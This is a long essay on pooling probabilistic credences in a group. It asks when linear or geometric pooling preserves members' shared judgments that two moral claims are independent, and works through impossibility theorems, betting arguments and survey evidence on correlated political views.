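Geometric pooling keeps A and B independent for Ruth and Carl. With equal weights, the geometric mean of 0.81 and 0.01 is 0.09, and so is the geometric mean of 0.09 and 0.09. All four states therefore get 0.09, which becomes 0.25 after rescaling.

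When there are only four states and nobody gives any of them a credence of zero, geometric pooling preserves a shared judgement that two claims are independent. Two claims are independent exactly when the credence in "both" times the credence in "neither" equals the credence in "only A" times the credence in "only B". For Ruth, 0.81 × 0.01 = 0.09 × 0.09. If this equation holds for each person's credences, it also holds for their geometric means. It still holds after rescaling, which multiplies both sides by the same amount.

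Genest and Wagner showed in 1987 that this success doesn't extend to larger problems. They considered every rule that applies the same function to the members' credences in each state and then rescales the results. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, state that with five or more states, only dictatorial rules of this kind preserve every shared independence. The theorem doesn't assume that the group must agree with its members when they all agree with one another. Dietrich and List say it rules out all non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative pools. (A multiplicative pool multiplies the members' credences instead of averaging them.) They don't mention the five-state minimum, which matters here because Ruth and Carl have only four states.

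With a fifth state, at least one of the four combinations of answers to A and B must contain two states. The credence in that combination is the sum of the credences in its states, and geometric means don't preserve sums. Suppose claim C is that the interests of animals in the far future should take priority over those of people alive now. Ines and Tom both think that C can be true only if A and B are both true. They both give A and B a credence of 0.5 each and treat them as independent, but they disagree about C.

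| State | Ines | Tom | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true, C true | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| A and B true, C false | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| Only A true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| Only B true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.263 |
| None true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.263 |

The geometric pool lowers the credence in A from 0.5 to about 0.474, and the credence in B given A to 0.444. A now counts slightly against B, because of a disagreement about something else. The linear pool keeps the claims independent in this case, because Ines and Tom agree about A and the between-person covariance of A and B is therefore zero. Neither method preserves independence in every case, though each does in some cases where the other fails.

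### Equal weights

The theorems so far allow dictatorship, which is sometimes reasonable. If one member of a panel has all the others' evidence and more, copying that member's credences may be the best the panel can do. But this option isn't open to people who regard each other as equally reliable. For such groups, Wagner (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, finds that, with a few exceptions, no rule that pools state by state and gives everyone equal weight can preserve every shared judgement of independence. The equal weight view is a common reason for averaging credences, so the result applies to the groups most likely to average.

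The table brings the theorems together. "Independence" in the middle column means the preservation of every shared independence.

| Year | Assumptions | Rules that satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Three or more states, eventwise pooling, respect for unanimous zeros | Linear pools |
| 1983 | The same, plus independence | Dictatorial rules |
| 1984 | Eventwise pooling, independence | Dictatorial and other degenerate rules |
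| 1987 | Five or more states, the same function applied to each state and then rescaled, independence | Dictatorial rules |
| 2011 | Pooling state by state, equal weights, independence | None, with a few exceptions |

### Accidental and intended independence

A group that wants to avoid dictatorship must give up some other condition, and Lehrer and Wagner chose independence preservation. They thought it would be interesting to find out which rules remain if one gives up eventwise pooling instead, but they expected the problem to be very difficult, because the group's credence in each state could then depend on every member's credences in all the states.

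They sacrifice independence because much of it is accidental. They imagine people estimating the chances of horses in a race. Suppose a bettor gives horse *a* a chance of 1/9, *b* 2/9, *c* 4/9 and the rest of the field 2/9. The bettor's credence is then 1/3 that *a* or *b* wins and 2/3 that *b* or *c* wins. Both claims are true only if *b* wins, which has a credence of 2/9. That is the product of 1/3 and 2/3, so the two claims are independent. The bettor has probably never thought about this and would have no reason to care. Even if all the bettors' credences happened to have this property, they would have no interest in making sure the pooled credences had it too.

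The bettor's credences are the same four numbers as Nadia's. Hers express the view that two moral questions are unrelated, but the bettor's don't. A pooling rule that receives only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

Moral credences can be accidentally independent as well. Suppose someone divides the same credences among four possibilities: 1/9 for utilitarianism, 2/9 for contractualism, 4/9 for virtue ethics and 2/9 for none of these. Then "utilitarianism or contractualism is correct" is independent of "contractualism or virtue ethics is correct". Nobody would hold that these claims are independent as a considered view about ethics. Lehrer and Wagner say that their point covers competing scientific hypotheses and any other case where people start by assigning credences to mutually exclusive possibilities. Credences in rival moral theories fit that description well, so their reply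 is strong in the moral case.

Ruth and Carl didn't begin with such a list. Ruth judged A, judged B, and judged that neither bears on the other, and her credence of 0.81 in "A and B" follows from those three judgments. Changing one credence shows how the two kinds of independence differ. If Ruth lowered her credence in A from 0.9 to 0.6, her credence in "A and B" would fall to 0.54, and the claims would still be independent. But if the person with credences in moral theories moved 1/9 from virtue ethics to "none of these", the independence would disappear. The product of the two credences would be 1/3 × 5/9, or about 0.185, while the credence in contractualism would still be 0.222.

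This weakens the last step in Lehrer and Wagner's argument. They ask why a rule should respect a shared independence when people disagree about the numbers on which it is based. With racehorses, the independence does depend on the numbers, but Ruth and Carl would both treat A and B as independent whatever their credences in them. Lehrer and Wagner concede part of this in a note, where they say that people sometimes assume independence in advance and for a reason, as with repeated trials, and that averaging can then produce "puzzling anomalies".

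Dietrich and List suggest that a pooling rule should preserve independences that reflect the causal structure connecting events, but needn't preserve the rest. In their example, climate experts might all judge that greenhouse gas concentrations and ice-free Arctic summers are unrelated. Moral claims don't cause one another, so the closest equivalent to a causal connection is probably a shared reason, as a principle of impartiality would be for A and B. A group would have to ask its members about their reasons, because their credences don't contain this information.

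### A bet that the group is sure to lose

Elkin and Pettigrew take a stricter view than Lehrer and Wagner, concluding that any group committed to being rational should preserve independence. They cite a 1996 argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group which fails to do so will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

A version with Ruth and Carl shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose the charity's board uses the average of Ruth's and Carl's credences as its prices for bets, but also follows their shared view that A has no bearing on B. (Nobody can settle a bet on a moral claim, so the bets serve only to expose an inconsistency.) The board then makes three trades.

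- It buys, for 0.41, a ticket that pays 1 if A and B are both true.
- It sells, for 0.25, a ticket that pays 0.5 if A is true.
- It sells, for 0.5, a ticket on B that counts only if A is true. This pays 1 if both are true and nothing if only A is, and the board refunds the price if A is false.

Each price looks fair to the board. Its average credences are 0.41 in "A and B" and 0.5 in A, and it prices the conditional ticket at 0.5 because it thinks learning A should leave its credence in B unchanged. The board takes in 0.75 and spends 0.41, so it is 0.34 ahead before the tickets are settled. If A and B are both true, it collects 1 and pays out 1.5. If only A is true, it pays out 0.5, and if A is false, it refunds 0.5. Settlement costs it 0.5 in every case, leaving a net loss of 0.16, which is the covariance that averaging created.

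But the sure loss depends on the third price. The average credences are consistent, and they imply a price of 0.82 for the conditional ticket. A board that charged 0.82 would gain 0.16 on the three trades if A is true and lose 0.16 if A is false, which is a fair gamble at a credence of 0.5 in A. So the bets show that a group can't use the average and also act on its members' judgment of independence, but not which of the two it should abandon. Lehrer and Wagner could accept the 0.82 and avoid the sure loss. The board's members might find that hard, since each thinks the conditional ticket should have the same price as a ticket on B alone.

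### How much the theorems rule out

The theorems assume that one rule must work for all the opinions people could have. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, an earlier conference version of the paper on equal weights, compares this requirement to the one in Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice, where a single voting rule must handle any set of preferences. As an alternative, Wagner considers looking only at the opinions a group actually has and preserving the independences that are "epistemically significant". A board that needs to pool its credences only once might reasonably settle for this. For a board made up of Ruth, Carl, Dana and Omar, equal weights already keep A and B independent.

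This helps little with linear pools, though. If the group is only Ruth and Carl, any weights that count them both create a correlation. In a larger group, some weights might cancel the correlation, but choosing them for that purpose would mean weighting people by what they believe rather than by how reliable they are.

Limiting the claims whose independence must be preserved helps more. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, which give 256 different claims, counting the trivial ones. Only three of these are the questions somebody wanted to ask, but full independence preservation applies to every pair of claims, including pairs of elaborate compounds that no one would ever consider. Pennock and Wellman think independence between such compounds has little descriptive value. A group that cares only about A and B can name those two questions in advance and protect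 them alone. The theorems don't rule that out, and Wagner's 2011 paper describes a method for protecting any fixed, finite set of questions.

Pennock and Wellman prove that, with three or more questions, even protecting independence only between the named questions is impossible for a non-dictatorial rule that treats each state separately before rescaling and adopts the members' credences whenever they all agree completely. If the rule may ignore complete agreement, it can protect the named questions by always giving every state the same credence, but such a rule is useless. A useful rule must therefore let the group's credence in "A and B" depend on more than the members' credences in that state and a common rescaling. One way is to multiply the average credences in A and in B.

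## Deciding whether the pooled correlation is an error or evidence

The impossibility theorems show how hard it is for a group to keep the independence its members agree on, but they don't settle whether it should, and sometimes it clearly shouldn't. Suppose Mira is certain that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, Jonas is certain that it lands heads 10% of the time, and both treat the tosses as independent. Leila knows only that one of them is right, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. Her credences about the first two tosses are the same as Ruth and Carl's average: 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed result. If the first toss lands heads, her credence in heads on the second should rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

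Treating the tosses as independent would be much more peculiar than averaging, though the discussion of the blog post *When experts disagree on probabilities* raises this case as a "peculiar consequence" of averaging. If Leila insisted on independence, with a credence of 0.5 in heads on each toss, she would still be at 0.5 after a hundred heads in a row. If she averages, she becomes almost certain after three heads that Mira is right.

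Leila doesn't reject anything that Mira and Jonas both know about coins. All three accept that once the bias is fixed, one toss gives no information about the next, but Leila doesn't know the bias. Their shared view matches a concept that Cozman describes in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence*. Two quantities are "strictly independent" relative to a set of probability distributions if they are independent under every distribution in the set, whether or not they are independent under an average of those distributions.

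Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the general rule that averaging is correct when several cases are possible, only one applies, and each probability is right for its own case. Leila's problem meets all three conditions. Linear pooling has been dismissed partly because it loses shared independences. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) suggests that this dismissal "may have been overly hasty", which seems right at least for coins.

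### How learning A changes the weights

A theorem that Howard Raiffa published in 1968 explains where the 0.82 comes from. Write Pᵢ(B given A) for person i's credence in B given A. The pool's conditional credence is its credence in "A and B" divided by its credence in A:

P(B given A) = Σ wᵢPᵢ(A)Pᵢ(B given A) / Σ wᵢPᵢ(A).

This is another weighted average, with new weights:

P(B given A) = Σ wᵢ′Pᵢ(B given A), where wᵢ′ = wᵢPᵢ(A) / Σ wⱼPⱼ(A).

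Conditioning a linear pool on A therefore multiplies each person's weight by their credence in A, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Ruth's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, and Carl's falls to 0.1. These are the same figures as in the lottery that picks one of them. Neither person changes their view of B, so all of the increase to 0.82 comes from giving Ruth more weight.

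Elkin and Pettigrew find this reweighting sensible. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses but disagree about whether a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race. A newspaper reports that she did. Daniel, who thought she had won, now has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should count for more. Elkin and Pettigrew use the example to defend linear pooling against a different objection, about whether a group should update before or after it pools. But they also consider it a serious fault that linear pooling can lose independence that everyone in the group agrees on. It is hard to hold both views, because if Daniel and Fang both thought that yesterday's result had no bearing on today's, giving Daniel more weight would itself create a correlation between the two races in the pooled credences.

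The weights can also change quickly. If the board came to accept both A and B, Ruth's weight would be 0.81 / 0.82, or about 0.99. The pooled credence would then nearly match hers on any third question, however remote from the first two. That would be reasonable if the only possibilities were that Ruth is right about everything or that Carl is, but few people would conclude from two questions in ethics that Ruth is right about everything.

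### When being right about A is evidence about B

A coin has the same bias on every toss, but Ruth and Carl are more like two people with opinions about two different coins, each tossed once. Learning that Ruth was right about the first coin supports her view of the second only if whatever made her right about the first also applies to the second.

A simple model measures how far trust carries over. Suppose an outsider decides by a fair draw whether to follow Ruth or Carl on A. With probability *s* the same choice also covers B, and with probability 1 − *s* the outsider makes a separate draw for B. The outsider's credence in "A and B" is then

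*s* × 0.41 + (1 − *s*) × 0.25,

and the credence in B given A is 0.5 + 0.32*s*. In a group of any size whose members all treat the claims as independent, the covariance is *s* times the between-person covariance. Linear pooling corresponds to *s* = 1, and multiplying the averages corresponds to *s* = 0. If *s* is 0.2, the person to follow on A has a 60% chance of also being the person to follow on B, and learning A raises the credence in B only to 0.564.

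A shared principle could make *s* large. Perhaps Ruth has high credence in both claims because she believes morality must be impartial, and Carl has low credence in both because he rejects that idea, though neither has noticed the connection. The truth of A would then support impartiality, which would in turn support B. The questions would really be linked, and the correlation would correct Ruth and Carl's oversight. It may still be the wrong size, because the 0.82 depends on how far apart their credences are, not on how strongly impartiality supports each claim.

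General moral competence could have the same effect without any link between the questions. If Ruth thinks more carefully about ethics than Carl does, her success on A is some reason to trust her on B. But competence can be very narrow. Jehle and Fitelson give an example, from Christensen, of two people who are equally good at recognizing flying animals and flying mammals, although one knows far more about mammals in general and the other is interested only in bats. A mistake on one question may even go with reliability on another. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* suggests, in a parenthetical remark on its Nixon example, that people who believe in extraterrestrials on Earth might reliably track the celebrities they suspect.

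Ruth's views on A and B may instead rest on neither a shared principle nor a shared competence. She may give high numbers to most claims on any survey, or she may have taken both positions from a political party that is no guide to ethics. In either case, her being right about A would not be evidence that she is right about B.

How the group learns A also matters. People can look up who won a race in a newspaper, but a charity's board can accept A only because some argument persuades it. If that argument is the one that originally convinced Ruth, she deserves some credit for recognizing its strength. If the argument is new, Ruth was right about A for other reasons, perhaps bad ones. If the board accepts the argument mainly because Ruth makes it, giving her more weight on B counts the board's trust in her twice.

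### When both people have good evidence

The two people the outsider is choosing between might both be reliable and have different evidence. Weatherson (2021) argues in *Mixing Expert Opinion* that the right response to two disagreeing experts depends on how their evidence is related. Tammet and colleagues give the rule for one important case, in which both people start from the same credence, report well-calibrated probabilities, and have evidence that is independent given the truth of the matter. The outsider should then multiply their odds and correct for the shared starting point.

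Suppose Ruth and Carl both started with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four states and then acquired separate evidence of this kind. For each state, the outsider multiplies Ruth's credence by Carl's and rescales. Each product is 0.0081 (either 0.81 × 0.01 or 0.09 × 0.09), so every state gets a credence of 0.25 and A and B stay independent. If A turns out to be true, the outsider learns that Carl's evidence about A was misleading, but good evidence is sometimes misleading, so this is no reason to doubt his evidence about B.

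Elkin and Pettigrew report another result, due to several researchers, that makes it difficult to justify averaging two people's credences by appealing to trust in both. Suppose an outsider would adopt Ruth's credence in some claim on hearing only hers, Carl's on hearing only his, and the average on hearing both. Call Ruth's credence *x* and Carl's *y*, and suppose the outsider doesn't know them in advance. On hearing only *x*, the outsider adopts *x*, which must also be the outsider's expectation of the average of *x* and *y*. The expected value of *y* given *x* must therefore be *x*, and by the same reasoning the expected value of *x* given *y* is *y*. It follows that *x*², *y*² and *xy* all have the same expected value, so (*x* − *y*)² has an expected value of zero. This means the outsider must be certain that Ruth and Carl agree. Unequal weights give the same result, provided both are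 positive.

Leila avoids this problem because she doesn't defer to Mira or Jonas. She already knows what each will say, so hearing it from only one of them doesn't change her view. Her average reflects her doubt about which of them is right, and the 0.82 for A and B would need to reflect the same kind of doubt.

### The case for keeping the members' judgment

Jehle and Fitelson object that averaging can override shared judgments about how evidence bears on a claim. Their objection concerns people who revise their own credences after finding that an equally competent person disagrees. *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities* (Wheeler 2019) also concerns disagreement between peers, and treats a principle called Preservation of Irrelevant Evidence as a necessary condition on any response to it.

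This argument is strong when applied to Ruth and Carl themselves. Under the equal weight view, each should regard the other as equally likely to be right about A, and likewise about B, but neither has to believe that whoever is right about A is also right about B. They can each move to 0.5 on both questions and still treat the claims as independent, unless they have some further reason to doubt their moral judgment as a whole.

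Jehle and Fitelson's second argument concerns Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the chooser also to take an open box containing $1,000. Many philosophers recommend taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed. In the standard Bayesian treatment, the choice and the contents are correlated, but they become independent if we suppose the right causal hypothesis.

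Suppose the chooser and a peer agree on the causal hypothesis. Given that hypothesis, the chooser has credence 0.9 in taking only the closed box and 0.9 that it contains the million, while the peer has 0.1 for each. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more on either set of credences, with $901,000 against $900,000 for the chooser and $101,000 against $100,000 for the peer. After averaging, the credence that the box contains the million is 0.82 given that the chooser takes only that box, and 0.18 given that the chooser takes both. Taking only the closed box now seems to be worth $820,000, against $181,000 for taking both. The chooser now favors taking only the closed box without having changed any belief about what causes what, which Jehle and Fitelson find unacceptable.

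The mistake in this example is to treat a correlation that comes from doubt about two people as if the choice could affect the contents of the box. No decision by the board can make animal suffering matter, which weakens the argument against using the correlation between A and B as evidence. The board would make a similar mistake, though, if it raised its credence in B because it had decided to act as if A were true, perhaps as a precaution, since that decision gives it no evidence about A.

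### What the bets prove

The board that traded on Ruth and Carl's opinions lost money only because it used two inconsistent sets of prices. The same is true in Elkin and Pettigrew's example, where Bill and Sue agree that a coin toss has nothing to do with the weather but disagree about the chances of heads and of rain. They sell a bookmaker four tickets, one for each combination of results, and each ticket pays $1,000 if its combination occurs. One set of prices uses the average of their credences in each combination, and the other uses the product of their average credences in the two results. The bookmaker buys each ticket at the lower price, which comes from the first set for two tickets and from the second set for the other two. Bill and Sue therefore collect $947.50 and pay out $1,000 whatever happens. If they used either set of prices for all four tickets, they would collect $1,000.

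In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, Kyburg and Pittarelli accept that odds based on an average are "perfectly coherent" and look for a loss in the long run instead. An agent who believes that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0.1 to 0.5 posts the averaged odds from their two-toss example, 0.13 for two heads and 0.17 for heads followed by tails. An opponent sells the agent a ticket that pays $100 on two heads, for $13, and buys one that pays $150 on heads followed by tails, for $25.50. If the chance of heads is *p*, the opponent's expected gain in dollars is

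−250*p*² + 150*p* − 12.5.

This is zero when *p* is 0.1 or 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at 0.3. So the agent loses in expectation if the truth lies between the two extremes, but not if one of them is correct. Leila knows that Mira or Jonas is right, so she has no expected loss from bets like these.

Kyburg and Pittarelli say that odds which keep the tosses independent would leave the opponent with an expected gain of zero. But they calculate this expectation using the independent odds, and the averaged odds also give an expected gain of zero when judged by their own probabilities. Independent odds are also vulnerable when judged by the possible values of *p*. Suppose the agent treats the tosses as independent with a 0.3 chance of heads. The opponent buys, for $9, a ticket that pays $100 if both tosses are heads, and sells, for $18, a ticket that pays $60 if the first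 toss is heads. The opponent's expected gain is 100*p*² − 60*p* + 9, or 100(*p* − 0.3)², which is positive for every value of *p* except 0.3.

The agent can avoid both traps by averaging over at least three possible biases, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The opponent's expected gain from any bets on two tosses is a quadratic in *p*, and at the agent's prices its average over the three biases is zero. If the gain is never negative, it must be zero at all three biases, and a quadratic with three zeros is zero everywhere. Averaging in this way makes the tosses correlated, so for someone who doesn't know the bias, the betting argument supports the correlation.

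### Two agreements that conflict

Members who agree that two claims are independent may also agree on how likely both are to be true. Suppose Dana has credence 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, Omar has the reverse, and both treat the claims as independent. Each then has credence 0.09 in "A and B", so the average is also 0.09. But their average credence in each claim is 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, almost three times the credence either of them has in the conjunction. If the group adopts a credence of 0.5 in each claim, it cannot keep both the members' agreement that the claims are independent and their agreement about the conjunction.

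Dana and Omar also agree on a credence of 0.09 that neither claim is true. To respect all three agreements, the group would need credences *p* in A and *q* in B such that

*pq* = 0.09 and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.09.

Together these imply that *p* + *q* = 1, so *p* must be 0.9 or 0.1. This means the group has to adopt either Dana's credences or Omar's.

The choice can change what a group decides. Suppose a program costs 0.15 and produces a benefit of 1 if A and B are both true, and nothing otherwise. Dana and Omar both expect it to lose 0.06, but a group that averages their credences in A and in B, then multiplies the two averages, expects a gain of 0.10 and approves it. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin which implies that, when people have the same values, only linear pooling guarantees that a group never reverses a preference all its members hold.

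On the other hand, Dana and Omar reach 0.09 for opposite reasons: Dana expects the program to fail because B is false, and Omar because A is false. Someone who trusted Dana about A and Omar about B would give the conjunction a credence of 0.81. In the earlier model, the credence in "A and B" is 0.25 − 0.16*s*. If one of the two is right about everything, *s* is 1 and the agreed 0.09 is correct. If being right about one question is no evidence of being right about the other, *s* is 0, the agreement on 0.09 is a coincidence, and the group should use 0.25.

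### Spurious correlations between necessary truths

Many philosophers think that basic moral truths are necessary, so if animal suffering counts equally, it could not have been otherwise. On that view, the moral claims A and B can't be correlated the way a parent's trait and a child's can, because neither varies from case to case. Yule could show that an association in his merged records was illusory by looking at each sex separately, but there is no population of cases in which to check whether A and B tend to be true together.

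Necessity also creates a problem for the formal theory. Elkin and Pettigrew represent a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. If A and B are both necessary truths, they are true in every world, so the theory would require Ruth to be certain of both. To represent moral credences, the theory has to replace possible worlds with combinations of answers that people can't rule out, even if only one of those combinations is possible.

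On that understanding, one necessary truth can be evidence about another. Suppose the two friends who disagreed about their restaurant bill also disagree about a second, unrelated bill. The correct answer to each is a matter of arithmetic. If a calculator shows that one friend was right about the first bill, that is a good reason to trust the same friend's answer to the second, unless both friends were guessing.

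A correlation between moral claims is therefore spurious if neither a link between the questions nor a shared source of reliability supports it. It can also be partly spurious. If *s* is really 0.2 for Ruth and Carl, learning A justifies raising the credence in B from 0.5 to 0.564, but not all the way to 0.82.

### What the pool is for

Wagner lists five things that pooled credences might represent: a rough summary of what people think, a compromise that lets a group make a decision, a consensus that everyone freely comes to hold after discussion, the opinion of an outside decision maker who has consulted the group, and the revised opinion of one member who regards the others as peers.

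The correlation is an accurate summary of the group's credences. People in the group who are more confident in A are also more confident in B, even if politics or answering habits explain why. It would be a mistake to read the 0.82 as a prediction of Ruth and Carl's average credence in B if they learned A, because that average would still be 0.5. Anyone who believes there are no moral truths to discover can use the pool as a summary, but can't treat success on A as evidence of reliability on B.

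The most important test of a compromise is whether the members can accept it. Ruth and Carl both think that A has no bearing on B, and they could reasonably object to a group opinion on which it does. Dana and Omar might have the opposite complaint if the board multiplied their averages and then funded a program that both expected to fail. The pooling rule doesn't determine which agreement matters more to the members, so they have to say. Elkin and Pettigrew argue that people who jointly adopt a pooling rule share responsibility for its results, which is a good reason to decide this before anyone relies on the numbers.

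Ruth and Carl could accept the correlation as part of a consensus if they discovered a common principle through discussion, or came to doubt their own moral judgment in general, but they may well do neither. The same is true of a single member who revises an opinion after hearing from peers.

An outside decision maker who wants to know what is morally true doesn't have to preserve what the members agree on. The members' judgment that A and B are unrelated is still evidence about the questions, and the decision maker needs to consider it along with what the members' records show about them and some idea of why they disagree. Without that information, the decision maker has no reason to believe the 0.82 that averaging produces.

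### A short procedure

1. Decide what the pooled credences are for. If they only describe the group, report the correlation as a fact about its members, and don't use it to update anyone's opinion of B.
2. Ask the members whether they really judge the claims to be unrelated, or whether their numbers just happen to satisfy the product rule. An accidental independence needs no protection.
3. For a compromise, show the members both candidates for the group's credence in "A and B" and let them choose. Then use the chosen set of credences for every decision, since mixing the two can lead to a sure loss.
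4. For evidence about moral truth, ask why the members disagree. If each has good, separate evidence, combine the evidence and keep the claims independent. If the doubt is about whom to believe, estimate *s* from any shared principle or from the members' records on other questions, and multiply the between-person covariance by it.
5. If nobody can estimate *s*, work out the decision with *s* = 0 and again with *s* = 1. If the answer is the same, the correlation doesn't matter for that decision. If it differs, find the value of *s* at which the decision changes, and ask whether the case for trusting the same people on both questions is strong enough to reach it.

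## Testing whether political alignment produces the correlation

To estimate *s* for Ruth and Carl, the board has to know why the person who is more confident in A is also more confident in B. In a large group, politics is an obvious possible explanation. Parties take positions on dozens of questions, and many of their supporters adopt the whole set, called a political bundle. If nothing else connects two moral questions in the pool, learning the answer to one shows only which party got it right, which helps with the other only if a party that is right on one question tends to be right on others.

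### Splitting the covariance by party

Suppose a group consists of two equal-sized parties, whose members disagree about whether abortion should be legal and whether gun control should be strict. Each member treats the two claims as independent. Within each party, a member's confidence in one claim doesn't help predict their confidence in the other.

| | Abortion should be legal | Gun control should be strict | Both |
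|---|---|---|---|
| First party, average credence | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Second party, average credence | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Pool | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

If the two claims were independent, the pooled credence in both would be 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. It is actually 0.31, so the covariance is 0.0625. Someone who adopted the pooled credences and then became certain that abortion should be legal would raise their credence in strict gun control from 0.45 to 0.56.

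The algebra that separates people's own covariances from the between-person covariance can also divide the between-person covariance by party. Write Wₖ for party k's share of the total weight, Cₖ for the covariance across its members, and p̄ₖ and q̄ₖ for its average credences. Then

between-person covariance = Σ WₖCₖ + Σ Wₖ(p̄ₖ − p̄)(q̄ₖ − q̄).

The first term is the covariance within parties, and the second is the covariance between party averages. In the example, each party's averages are 0.25 away from the pool's on both claims, so the second term is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is the whole covariance. An analyst can often calculate the second term from published tables that give each party's answers one question at a time, but calculating the first requires each person's answers to both questions.

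Reporting the two parts is better than giving the percentage of the correlation that is due to party. Suppose that in each party, half the members are 0.1 above their party's average on both claims and half are 0.1 below it on both. The part within parties is then 0.01, and party differences account for 86% of the total of 0.0725. If the members who are 0.1 above on one claim are instead 0.1 below on the other, the part within parties is −0.01, and party differences account for 119% of the new total of 0.0525.

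### Correlated answers in American surveys

*Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) summarizes a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that Americans' positions on one political issue in the 1950s usually did not predict their positions on others. Most political scientists accept Converse's conclusion that ordinary psychology does little to connect such views. On the usual account, politicians and commentators combine unrelated positions to attract broad coalitions, and people who follow politics learn which positions go together.

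Baldassarri and Gelman's *Partisans without Constraint* (2008) used National Election Study data from 1972 to 2004 to measure "issue partisanship", the correlation between people's views on an issue and their party identification, and "issue alignment", the correlation between their views on two issues. Issue partisanship increased substantially, but there was little evidence that issue alignment did. According to an abstract of the paper in Good Authority's *partisanship ideology and issue attitudes*, issue alignment rose by two percentage points of correlation per decade, and issue partisanship rose more than twice as fast.

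These trends are compatible even if party explains all of the alignment. In that case, the correlation between two issues is roughly the product of each issue's correlation with party. If both correlations with party rose from 0.15 to 0.28, the correlation between the issues would rise only from about 0.02 to 0.08. People can therefore sort noticeably into parties before their views on separate issues become closely connected.

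Later data show stronger connections. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, cites a Pew Research Center report that ideological consistency among Americans rose dramatically between 1994 and 2014. Joshi also reports a 2018 survey in which Simon Cullen asked 406 paid online participants how far they agreed with nine political claims. The correlations between their answers to each claim and their political identification, on a seven-point scale, ranged from 0.478 to 0.576 in absolute value.

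The product rule gives a rough test of whether identification could explain the links between issues. If identification explained them entirely, no pair of answers could correlate at more than 0.576 × 0.576, or 0.33. Joshi gives correlations for four pairs, and all four exceed this limit.

| Pair of claims | Correlation | Least that identification leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigration is a serious problem; the government should increase gun control | −0.385 | 0.05 |
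| The minimum wage should rise; the police unfairly target African Americans | 0.441 | 0.11 |
| A carbon tax is a good idea; same-sex couples should be able to marry | 0.381 | 0.05 |
| Abortion is usually wrong; same-sex couples should be able to marry | −0.544 | 0.21 |

Political identification could account for most of the correlation in every row, but it leaves the most unexplained for abortion and marriage, where religion probably influences both answers. The calculation assumes that average answers change in equal steps along the political scale. A single question about identification measures people's politics imperfectly, so some of the unexplained correlation may also be political. A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain the two negative correlations, because it would make answers to any two statements correlate positively.

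The four pairs don't seem unusual. A single left–right dimension accounts for 44.2% of the variation in the nine answers, which is about what one would expect if every pair correlated at 0.37.

These are all correlations across people. The correlation between the claims in a linear pool is weaker unless people are certain of their answers. For example, suppose credences about the minimum wage and the police each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A correlation of 0.441 across people would produce a correlation of only 0.16 in the pool, and learning that one claim is true would raise the credence in the other from 0.5 to 0.58.

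The size of the correlation also depends on who is asked. According to Joshi, a 2016 study by Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban found that Americans' views on race and economics correlate strongly with each other but much less with their views on religious issues such as abortion. The exception was non-Hispanic whites in the top fifth for education and similar advantages, whose views on all these subjects were more closely connected. A panel of highly educated people could therefore produce a larger correlation than the public would.

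### Links that change direction between countries

If one moral claim logically supported another, it would do so in every country. Malka and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 325,802 people in 99 nations, collected between 1989 and 2014, to test whether right-wing cultural views go with right-wing economic views. In the table, sexual morality combines views on abortion and homosexuality. A positive correlation means that people further right on one subject tend to be further right on the other.

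| Cultural view | Economic view | Average correlation within nations | Nations with a significant positive correlation | Nations with a significant negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
| Sexual morality | Business ownership | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
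| Women's role at work | Social welfare | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role at work | Business ownership | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

The sign of the correlation does change between nations. Views on sexual morality and business ownership had a significant positive correlation in 20 of the 96 nations with data on both, and a significant negative one in 34. Chance alone would produce two or three of each. Depending on the pair of views, 52% to 84% of formerly communist countries had a negative correlation, compared with 23% to 46% of other countries.

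Cultural and economic views tended to be slightly negatively correlated, except among politically engaged people in developed or less traditional countries, for whom the correlation was near zero or slightly positive. This fits the idea that people learn from political debate which views go together as left or right. Class and temperament can also link people's answers to two questions, even if they pay no attention to parties. People with less education and income, or a stronger need for security and certainty, tended to be further right on culture and further left on economics.

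The reversals also count against explaining these correlations by moral competence. If people who are good at ethics tend to be right about both sexual morality and public ownership, competence would push the correlation in the same direction everywhere, whatever the right answers are. So if the correlation is positive in one country and negative in another, something other than competence must be responsible in at least one of them.

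This argument assumes that the questions mean the same thing in both places, which is doubtful for business ownership in a country that recently had a planned economy. The average correlations are also tiny, and Malka and colleagues warn that their results don't show what causes what. Still, in their literature review *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020), Johnston and Ollerenshaw also conclude that these correlations vary in size and direction across people and countries. Correlations within each country leave out differences between national averages, so anyone who pools opinions from several countries must add a term for those differences.

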